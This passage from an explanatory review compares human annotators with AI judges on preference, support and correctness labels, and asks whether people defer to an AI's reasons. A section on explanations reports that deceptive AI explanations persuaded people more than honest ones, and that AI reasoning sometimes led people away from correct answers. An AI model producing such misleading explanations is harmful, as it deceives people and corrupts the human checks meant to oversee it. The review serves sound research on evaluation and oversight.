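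Chiang and colleagues think the students agreed with each other more than with the voters mainly because the voters made mistakes or missed factual errors. That fits the Llama battles, but in the GPT-3.5 battles the second student agreed more often with the voters than with the first student.

The lopsided pairings make the results harder to interpret. The students gave GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 82.5% to 89.4%. If they called few ties, someone who knew nothing about the questions and always voted for GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with the students more often than the voters or the AI judge did.

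*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found a clearer advantage for AI on a different task, rating summaries. When language models and Mechanical Turk workers gave different ratings, experts' ratings were more often closer to the models'. This held even when the models were relatively unsure.

### Predicting what searchers wanted

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft scored judgments of search results against the preferences of the people who had made the searches, which crowdworkers can't easily supply. Bing users, including employees and members of the public, marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher had preferred one result to the other. The researchers could then check how often GPT-4 and other people ranked the preferred result higher.

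GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than a typical crowdworker in relative terms. Microsoft employees, mostly scientists and engineers who worked on search quality, were 24% more accurate, and the best-trained crowdworkers were 19% more accurate. Thomas and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates, but because GPT-4's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a typical crowdworker was right at most 78% of the time.

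Search results are simpler to compare than long responses, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in showing that its cheaper system worked. The team had also chosen GPT-4's prompt because its results agreed with searchers' feedback, which would favour GPT-4 if some of the same feedback went into the final score. This may not have mattered much, because in a separate test on a public collection of documents, the prompt that did best on half of the documents almost always beat the original prompt on the other half.

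In the same test, GPT-4's agreement with the original human assessors depended on how its prompt was worded. The researchers paraphrased one prompt in 42 ways, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious difference between the good versions and the bad ones. A comparison that uses one prompt may therefore show the judge well below its best, just as a poor pooling method can make the crowd look worse than it is.

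### Mathematics and code

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a recent repeat in mathematics. Thirteen people graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The researchers then tested AI judges on 292 of the proofs. The human graders had marked 36% of those 292 correct.

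GPT-5 matched the human grade on 89.3% of proofs, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority grade from five runs. They compare this with how often two human graders agreed on proofs that both had marked, which was 90.4%. The human figure comes from a different sample of the same corpus, so the comparison isn't quite on identical items.

Two graders who agree 90.4% of the time are probably each more accurate than that. If each has the same error rate p and they err independently, then

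0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 0.05, so each grader is right about 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5. If its accuracy is a and the human grades are 95% accurate, then

0.893 = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

and a is about 0.94. On these assumptions, GPT-5 and a former olympiad contestant were about equally reliable. With 292 proofs, GPT-5's measured agreement has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

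However, the graders may have made some of the same mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and two graders can easily overlook the same subtle error. For much of the project, the graders also saw a list of possible problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which could have brought their grades closer to an AI judge's. But the researchers found no significant change in how often the graders agreed with o4-mini.

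Other models from the same period did far worse than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human grades on 70.6% of proofs and GPT-4.1 on 61.4%, while rejecting every proof would have matched them on 64%.

The best evidence on code comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors and AI models then reviewed the programs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent 50 minutes on each program.

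Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. They did so even though the test favoured people in one respect, since the contractors inserting the bugs were supposed to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

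But the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. For a preference label, false alarms matter as much as missed bugs. Suppose one reviewer flags 80% of buggy programs and 40% of sound ones, while another flags 60% of buggy programs and 10% of sound ones. If half of the programs have bugs, the first reviewer is right 70% of the time and the second 75%. McAleese and colleagues evaluated critiques rather than verdicts, so their results don't show whether people or models would pick the better program more often.

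An AI judge was also too strict in *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce code from language-modelling research. When the judge and human annotators disagreed about a program, the humans nearly always called it correct and the judge called it wrong. The judge compared each program with a reference solution and could reject working code that took a different approach. The human verdicts were closer overall to the results of automated tests, although programs with bugs can pass tests.

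The table brings together the main comparisons. The human and AI figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Task | Standard | Humans | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentence segments (He and colleagues) | One biomedical expert | Best crowd result 81.5%, PhD student 85.9% | GPT-4 83.6% |
| Preferring a sound answer to one with major errors (Wu and Aji) | Planted errors | Crowd 59%, experts 83% (from ratings) | GPT-4 97%, Claude 1 88% (from ratings) |
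| Choosing the better chatbot response (Chiang and colleagues) | Two students who checked facts | 73% to 83% agreement | GPT-4 76% to 81% agreement |
| Ranking search results (Thomas and colleagues) | The searcher's own preference | Best crowdworkers +19%, employees +24%, relative to typical crowdworkers | GPT-4 +28%, relative to typical crowdworkers |
| Grading proofs (Dekoninck and colleagues) | Human grades | 90.4% agreement, on other proofs | GPT-5 89.3% agreement |

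No published study appears to have given human annotators and the strongest 2026 AI judges the same pairs of mathematical or coding responses and scored both with an answer key. A May 2026 study, *Label Over Logic?*, compared people and language models on the same arguments, some of which contained fallacies. Labels describing who wrote an argument biased people more than the models, and the two groups had trouble with different fallacies. But both groups rated the logic of single arguments, so the study doesn't show how often either would choose the better of two responses.

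The models have improved a great deal since most of these comparisons, as their JudgeBench scores show. Crowdworkers probably haven't improved as much on hard technical questions, unless they are using the same models. The gap in mathematics and code is therefore probably wider now than the older studies suggest, but we can only guess how wide until someone gives the JudgeBench pairs to people with enough time to work through them.

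## Whom does a fresh assessor side with on disputed items?

Having someone new decide only the disputed items is much cheaper than building a trusted label for every item. Three studies that did this got different results. In one, a fresh assessor judging whether a source supports a sentence sided with GPT-4o more often than with trained human assessors. In another, experts who rechecked four older datasets of factual claims sided slightly more often with the original labels than with the AI judges, except where the judges were very confident. In a 2026 audit of benchmarks, adjudicators overturned most of the disputed labels in one benchmark and almost none in another.

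None of these studies rechecked crowd votes on which of two responses is better. Most of their items concern whether a text is accurate or supported, which is only part of what a preference label records.

### Does the source support the sentence?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology. One of its 2024 tasks tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and then writes an answer citing them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o judged the citations.

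The answers came from 45 systems and covered 36 questions from Bing's search logs. The labeller read the first passage each sentence cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose "full support" if the passage backed everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it backed only some of it, and "no support" if it backed none of it.

On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own (post-editing) and produced 4,165. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same study, gives the full breakdown, which the table groups by how far apart the two labels were.

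| GPT-4o's label compared with the assessor's | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One level more generous | 24.9% | 13.9% |
| Two levels more generous | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| One level stricter | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| Two levels stricter | 1.5% | 1.3% |

When GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, GPT-4o usually rated the support higher. It did so in 70% of disagreements in the from-scratch condition.

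Agreement was 16 points higher when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. The whole difference came from one-level disagreements, which fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, while two-level disagreements stayed at about 7.5%. The two conditions used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the assessors seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label on close calls and kept objecting when they thought it was badly wrong. Some may have deferred to it, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their labels became more accurate.

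To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues randomly chose 537 disputed pairs of a sentence and a passage, about 15 from each question, and had one new person label them from scratch.

| New assessor's label on disputed pairs | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| Matched the NIST assessor | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
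| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |

GPT-4o led by 20 points in the from-scratch condition, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points on about 330 disputed pairs. In the post-editing condition it led by 15 points, with a margin of error of 13. The post-editing result is perhaps more surprising, because the NIST assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels on those pairs and might be expected to have had good reasons for rejecting them.

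If the new assessor was always right, multiplying GPT-4o's lead by the share of items in dispute gives a rough estimate of the difference in accuracy over all items:

- From scratch: (0.51 − 0.31) × 0.44 ≈ 0.09
- Post-editing: (0.52 − 0.37) × 0.28 ≈ 0.04

GPT-4o would then be about 9 points more accurate than assessors working from scratch and about 4 points more accurate than assessors who could see its label. These figures are approximate, partly because the researchers sampled each question equally, regardless of how many disputes it had.

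### Why the kappas are so low

The kappa of −0.03 between the two human assessors is low largely because the sample contains only pairs that GPT-4o and the NIST assessor labeled differently. The new assessor could therefore match at most one of the two labels on each pair.

The effect is easiest to see when there are two labels and everyone uses them equally often. If an assessor sides with the judge in a share s of disputes, their kappa is 2s − 1 with the judge and 1 − 2s with the annotator, so the two kappas add up to zero. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate judge and an 80% accurate annotator, a perfect assessor sides with the judge in 69% of disputes. Their kappa is then 0.38 with the judge and −0.38 with the annotator, even though the annotator is right on 80% of items overall.

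With three levels of support, the new assessor could also reject both labels, so the kappas don't have to cancel out exactly. But a high kappa with one side still rules out a high kappa with the other. The kappa of −0.03 means the new assessor matched the NIST labels on disputed pairs about as often as chance would predict. It doesn't mean the NIST assessors were guessing, since their kappa with GPT-4o was about 0.33 over all the from-scratch pairs, including those where they and GPT-4o agreed.

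### Was the new assessor right, or just generous?

The new assessor chose full support for half of the disputed pairs, while the NIST assessors chose no support for 47% of them. GPT-4o usually gave the more generous label, so anyone who read the passages generously would tend to agree with it. Shared generosity could therefore explain some of GPT-4o's lead.

Full and partial support can be hard to tell apart, as one example from Thakur and colleagues shows. An answer about Taylor Swift stated that some partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety, and the printed part of the passage describes one such partner. The NIST assessor chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Thakur and colleagues count this as GPT-4o's mistake, but its label seems defensible because the answer mentions partners in the plural.

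Other mistakes are much clearer. One sentence stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages as 19, but the NIST assessor chose no support. According to Thakur and colleagues, the assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, apparently because they hadn't read it carefully. Occasionally they made the opposite mistake, as when an assessor chose full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles that the passage didn't support at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew.

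GPT-4o made different mistakes. It could confuse related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and chose full support when the passage backed only the beginning. It also chose partial support for passages that shared the sentence's theme but backed none of it.

Thakur and colleagues also had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B label the disputed pairs. It agreed with GPT-4o far more than the new assessor did, with kappas of 0.60 in the from-scratch condition and 0.46 in the post-editing condition. Its kappas with the NIST assessors were −0.20 and −0.06. Both models chose partial support for about half of the disputed pairs, so some of their agreement probably comes from a shared tendency to choose that label. Researchers who used Llama as the adjudicator would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's advantage.

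The human evidence comes from one person, whom the conference version calls an expert without describing their qualifications. The sample also included no pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessors agreed, so it couldn't reveal mistakes they shared. A second assessor would have helped a lot, if only to show how often two careful readers agree on whether support is full or partial.

The disputes made little difference to how the systems ranked. GPT-4o and the from-scratch assessors put about 94% of system pairs in the same order, even though they disagreed on 44% of individual labels. GPT-4o's lenient labels raised most systems' scores together, and many other errors presumably cancelled out.

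### Which benchmark labels survive a recheck?

Li and colleagues rechecked benchmark labels in their study of JEV and GPT-6, and the labels held up very unevenly. The researchers fixed their blinded protocol before anyone labelled an item. They took 990 items from three benchmarks and rechecked all 163 on which either judge contradicted the supplied label, along with 20 controls.

JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with each other on 108 of these items. On JudgeBench, the benchmark of hard questions with checkable answers, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV in 1, and left 11 undecided. GPT-6 won all the decided disputes about reasoning (27), code (9) and mathematics (7), and won 14 to 1 on questions of knowledge. Its lead was smaller elsewhere, at 17 to 5 on RewardBench, with 7 undecided, and 8 to 2 on HaluEval.

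These large differences are between a strong AI judge and a weaker one, so we can learn little about people from them. The JudgeBench labels already favoured GPT-6 on 60 of the 69 disputes. The 55 items where JEV and GPT-6 agreed with each other against the label are more useful for comparing AI judges with supplied labels.

| Benchmark | Labels both judges contradicted | Adjudicators sided with the judges | Adjudicators sided with the label | Undecided |
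|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

GPT-6 also contradicted some labels that JEV accepted. Including those, it contradicted 32 labels on HaluEval and 24 on JudgeBench. The published totals imply that on HaluEval the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 28 of the 32 and with the label on 3. On JudgeBench they sided with GPT-6 on 2 and with the label on 5, and couldn't choose on the other 17.

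Much of this difference probably comes from how the labels were made. None of the labels are crowd votes. JudgeBench labels come from answer keys and programs that check the responses. RewardBench combines preference labels from several sources. The HaluEval items in the audit come from a set that gives each question one correct answer and one hallucinated answer. If the supposedly hallucinated answer is right, the label is wrong even though no annotator misjudged anything.

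That seems to have happened often. Of the 24 HaluEval labels that the adjudicators overturned in the table, 23 marked an answer as hallucinated even though the supplied evidence supported it. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that some answers labeled wrong in HaluEval mean the same as the correct one. The 24 to 1 result is therefore good evidence that AI judges can find bad labels, but it only weakly suggests that they read more carefully than people.

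Each JudgeBench pair is supposed to contain one correct and one incorrect response. But among the 10 undecided pairs that both judges had failed, the adjudicators found both responses acceptable on 6, neither acceptable on 2, and couldn't tell on the other 2. So some of GPT-6's apparent mistakes on JudgeBench were probably reasonable choices on questions with more than one defensible answer.

Correcting the labels changed which judge scored higher on HaluEval. On the 240 audited answers, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% with the original labels. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. The corrected scores are probably too high, because nobody rechecked the labels that both judges accepted, apart from six controls. The change in order is more believable because it depends only on the items where the judges differed, but there were only ten of those. The corrections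 barely changed the JudgeBench scores. GPT-6 rose from 93.1% to 93.7%, and JEV stayed at 78.6%.

The adjudication was less reliable on RewardBench. Before the final decisions, the team member who labelled every item and the AI model that made the second pass agreed on 93% of the HaluEval items and 84% of the JudgeBench items, but only 58% of the RewardBench items, with a kappa of 0.29. With agreement that low, a different adjudicator could easily have reversed the 5 to 4 result on RewardBench, which is the closest of the three to ordinary preference data.

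The adjudicators also belonged to the research team and knew the study's purpose. Hiding the labels from them limits the bias this could cause, but outside adjudicators would have been better.

### When a panel of models flags the label

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Omer Nahum and colleagues used AI judges to search existing datasets for wrong labels. They took 160 items from each of four datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and its label records whether the second is factually consistent with the first. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled the items using four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities to get one combined verdict on each item.

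Two of the paper's authors then relabelled the items where the panel's label differed from the original. They worked separately, without seeing either label, then discussed the items they disagreed on. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Dataset | Disputed items, out of 160 | Experts sided with the panel | Experts sided with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
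| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 21 |
| MNBM (news summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 |

Despite the paper's title, the original labels were slightly more accurate than the panel, at 87% versus 85%, assuming the experts were right and the agreed labels were correct. Still, 84 wrong labels out of 640 is a lot for datasets that researchers use to grade models. Allowing for sampling error, Nahum and colleagues estimate that at least 3% of all PAWS labels and at least 16% of all BEGIN labels are wrong.

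Many of the errors are easy to verify. One source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The accompanying text says she is the nominee in 2016, but it was originally labeled inconsistent. In another item, a paraphrase turns a man's twin into his "twin father", but it was originally labeled accurate.

The panel's confidence helped identify wrong labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* reports that over two thirds of the original labels were wrong in disputes where the panel was more than 95% confident. Since the panel was right in only 46% of all disputes, it must have been right in less than half of those where it was less confident.

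The experts also missed some discrepancies. They agreed on 76% of items before their discussion and 93% afterwards. When an expert changed a label, they usually changed it from consistent to inconsistent, because the other expert had noticed a discrepancy. This suggests that a single expert would have left a fair number of errors in place, and that two may still have left a few.

### Crowdworkers on the same material

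Most of the original labels in these datasets came from trained annotators, often by majority vote. Nahum and colleagues also hired ordinary Mechanical Turk workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item, and the results were much worse. The researchers rejected almost half of the submissions for problems such as copied text or meaningless explanations. Even in the accepted submissions, agreement between workers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07.

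The workers tended to err by calling inconsistent items consistent. By majority vote, they called 76% of the items consistent, far more than either the original or the corrected labels did. Among items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both sets of labels. This pattern would fit skimming, because a reader who misses a discrepancy will think the text is fine.

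Workers who completed more items tended to be more accurate. They may have improved with practice, or the more careful people may have kept going.

Nahum and colleagues repeated part of their study on the SummEval dataset, where five crowdworkers and three experts had rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, fluency and factual consistency. These ratings are closer to preference data, because qualities such as coherence are partly a matter of judgment. The researchers counted a dispute only when the crowdworkers' median rating and the rating from a panel of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash differed by more than one point. A looser rule would have flagged over half the dataset.

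The experts' ratings were usually closer to the panel's. The experts had made them years earlier for a different project, so neither the dispute nor any wish to support the models could have influenced them.

The workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings, even though the workers agreed with one another nearly as much as the experts did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 for the workers and 0.58 for the experts). A researcher who checked only the agreement among the workers would have thought their labels were reasonably good.

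### What corrected labels did to model scores

Nahum and colleagues rescored nine models on the four datasets of factual claims after correcting the labels. The table shows the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (on the panel) | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 (on the panel) | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 62% | 68% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the datasets | 76% | 73% |
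| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on related datasets | 87% | 87% |

The gains for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are partly a result of the method, because the experts reviewed only items on which the panel had contradicted the label. GPT-4o and Mistral were not on the panel, so their gains are better evidence that the original labels made language models look worse than they were. Their gains may still be too large, because language models often make the same mistakes, and the experts never reviewed items on which the panel and the original label were both wrong.

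The researchers had trained DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, on other items from the same datasets with the original labels, so it probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Among items whose original labels were wrong, the experts marked 58% as consistent, while DeBERTa marked only 36%. After the corrections, DeBERTa fell from second to eighth in a ranking of how well the models separated consistent from inconsistent texts, and GPT-4 rose from third to first.

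The researchers also tried correcting the training labels without human review. They either removed or reversed the labels that the panel confidently contradicted, then retrained DeBERTa. Its performance improved by up to 4%, whereas making the same changes to randomly chosen items did not help. This suggests that most of the confident corrections were right. But the researchers measured the improvement on test labels that they had corrected only where the same panel objected, which would tend to favour a model trained on the panel's verdicts.

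### What kind of item do human labels get wrong?

The clearest human errors in these studies are reading mistakes, in which the first labeller overlooked a deciding detail in the text that a second reader could easily confirm. A NIST assessor missed two ages in a short passage, and whoever approved the "twin father" paraphrase missed one added word. Errors like these are most likely when people have many similar texts to read and little reason to spend long on each one.

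AI judges are well suited to catching such errors when they have the source text. Without it, they can do much worse, as in the HaluEval test where three judges were close to chance on general answers. So GPT-4o's lead over the NIST assessors supports trusting an AI judge to check a claim against a document, but not from memory.

How people produced the original labels also seems to matter. GPT-4o did best against single readings by the NIST assessors. The panel of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 narrowly lost to labels that mostly came from several trained annotators, and it did worst on PAWS, where five people had labelled each item. GPT-6 rarely showed a JudgeBench answer key to be wrong. The judges and tasks also differed, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that AI judges win disputes mostly by catching slips that a second or third reader would also have caught.

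For ordinary preferences, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. The SummEval experts were closer to the AI panel than to the crowdworkers. On RewardBench the adjudicators split almost evenly, and even the two careful passes often disagreed. The graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes didn't clearly favour GPT-4 or the voters. If careful assessors can't agree on which response is better, an assessor's choice of label is better evidence of their own preferences than of who made a mistake.

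When a confident AI judge contradicts a human label about a supplied text, that is therefore a good reason to recheck the label, but not a good enough reason to overwrite it automatically. Even when the panel of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 was more than 95% confident, up to a third of the labels it contradicted were right.

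## Do annotators change their minds when shown the judge's reasons?

Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 while collecting votes for MT-Bench. When annotators disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasons and asked whether they wanted to change their vote. The annotators called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures don't show how many of the original votes were wrong, because people sometimes give up correct answers too.

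### The MT-Bench procedure

If a vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface displayed GPT-4's written judgment under the notice "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" The notice didn't mention that an AI had written the judgment. Labellers could call the judgment reasonable but keep their vote, call it reasonable and ask to change their vote, or call it wrong. If the reported percentages cover all the disputes, labellers wanted to change 34% of their votes, kept 41% while calling the judgment reasonable, and called the judgment wrong in the other 25%.

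Calling a judgment "reasonable" is a much weaker endorsement than calling it "right". Someone who prefers a short answer can see why another person would choose a detailed one and still keep their vote. The 75% figure mostly shows that GPT-4's judgments were rarely absurd.

Some of the labellers in the 34% had probably missed something. In the published example, the task was to write headlines about bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully. According to GPT-4's judgment, only one of the two responses addresses the ethics. A labeller who had overlooked that part of the request could confirm this in seconds. Slips were likely, because labellers earned $20 for 20 two-part questions, or about $35 an hour, which means they spent under two minutes on each question.

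But GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong, as when it repeated a miscount on the inequality question. A labeller who had correctly chosen the other response would have switched to the wrong one if they had trusted GPT-4's working.

The procedure had no control group. Labellers reconsidered only the disputed items, nobody read another person's reasons for the opposite choice, and nobody reconsidered without being shown reasons. The changed votes would also make up a fairly small part of the dataset, roughly 5% to 12%, because GPT-4 and the labellers differed on about 15% of comparisons when ties are excluded and about 34% when they are included.

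### Noticing a mistake or deferring to the judge

An annotator might change a vote because the judge's reasons reveal a mistake, or because the judge sounds authoritative. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing annotators both correct and incorrect reasons and counting the changes in each direction.

Let a be the chance that an annotator gives up a wrong vote after reading reasons for the right one, and b the chance that an annotator gives up a right vote after reading reasons for the wrong one. Annotators who change only when they find a real mistake have a b close to zero. For annotators who simply defer, a and b are equal. If the judge is right in a share r of disputes, the share of disputed votes that change is

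ra + (1 − r)b

On MT-Bench, labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to switch to its choice in 34% of disputes after seeing its judgment. If they switched only when GPT-4 was right, it must have been right in at least 34% of the disputes. But if they deferred about a third of the time whether or not it was right, GPT-4 could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the disputes.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring a and b in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience, and collected 939 answers to multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

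| Change after reading the analysis | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that became right | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 5.6% | 10.3% |

Here a is 0.364 and b is 0.103, so participants were about 3.5 times as likely to give up a wrong answer when the AI was right as to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Blind deference therefore can't be the whole explanation. The difference doesn't prove that the analyses revealed mistakes, though, because people who answered correctly at first may have known the subject better and been harder to sway.

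The 17.4% who moved to the right answer when the AI had the wrong one can't have been copying it. Some may have found useful facts in the analysis, and others may just have benefited from thinking again. A group that reconsidered without seeing any analysis would have shown how much thinking again helps by itself.

Cheng and colleagues coded participants' explanations for changing their minds, and 58.9% of the coded cases involved deferring to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Participants wrote these explanations after seeing the correct answer, which may have affected their memory of why they changed. Deferring was also sensible for many of them, since the AI was right in 65% of trials. But an annotator who defers repeats the judge's opinion and adds no new evidence about who was right.

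### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Experiments comparing AI answers with and without explanations have had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers when they saw an explanation, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from more of its wrong answers with an explanation (47.5%) than without one (27.5%). This is good evidence that reasons can help people check a conclusion. They may have helped here because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to test an argument.

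In two other studies, people deferred more to the AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the AI was right, but lowered it to 17.2% when the AI was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

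Explanations can persuade people even when they are designed to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading AI explanations, some of which argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones.

People can be talked out of correct answers, even to common-sense questions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against both the correct answer and a wrong answer to each of 100 everyday questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was a bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs. Annotators rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5,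 and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from other annotators who saw no arguments.

| Argument shown | Correct answer's rating | Wrong answer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

The two figures in each cell come from two sets of 50 questions. Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, partly because those answers started with high ratings and had further to fall. Even arguments for correct answers slightly lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely "plausible" makes people doubt it.

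Showing both arguments was a fairer test than showing only the opposing one. Correct answers still scored higher than wrong ones on average, but even this test reduced the gap, from 1.76 to 0.97 points on one set and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the other. MT-Bench labellers who read only GPT-4's argument against their vote had a more one-sided test.

### Evidence without a verdict

What annotators see matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help crowdworkers decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of them correctly.

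Crowdworkers who worked alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong, even though the interface repeatedly warned that the AI could be mistaken. When they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy was 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so they gained less from its correct judgments but were no longer misled by its errors.

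The researchers also showed crowdworkers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy either, so the crowdworkers may have ignored both arguments. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool had become better at the task, and they were less accurate overall when they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they worked alone. Seeing a judge's opinion may therefore reduce accuracy more for skilled annotators, at least on items where the judge is weak.

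### Anchoring on a label alone

People often move towards an AI label even when it comes with no reasons. NIST's assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger effect. The study's 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In the main experiment, five people tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

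Without suggestions, crowdworkers' tags overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's. When crowdworkers saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Hiding the source, as the MT-Bench notice did, may therefore do little to prevent anchoring.

The crowdworkers didn't seem to be rushing, since they spent no less time on each excerpt than those who worked without suggestions and failed attention checks about as often. Some suggestions may have improved their tags by reminding them of themes they would otherwise have missed. But GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well its tags matched the crowd's, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although GPT-4's tags hadn't changed. Researchers who used the tags made with suggestions as an answer key would conclude that GPT-4 was much better at the task.

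A detailed explanation can make people more likely to change their minds. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. The odds of changing a classification were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. Participants also became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's known leaning.

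However, annotators don't always defer to the AI. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave evaluators translations in which an AI had marked possible errors. The evaluators spent less than half as long on each error, the quality of their annotations stayed the same, and the researchers found little automation bias. A mark on a specific phrase may be easier to check than a verdict on a whole response.

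In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who viewed AI less favourably checked its labels more accurately because they missed fewer mistakes, although they also changed more labels that were already right. Paying bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Critiques of code and "flawless" answers

OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments provide some of the best evidence that an AI's reasons can reveal mistakes people have missed. McAleese and colleagues gave some human code reviewers a draft review by CriticGPT, which they could edit. The resulting reviews covered the serious problems much more thoroughly than reviews people wrote alone, and contractors preferred them 60% of the time.

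The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they weren't just accepting whatever it wrote. Still, reviews by people working with CriticGPT contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than reviews by people working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

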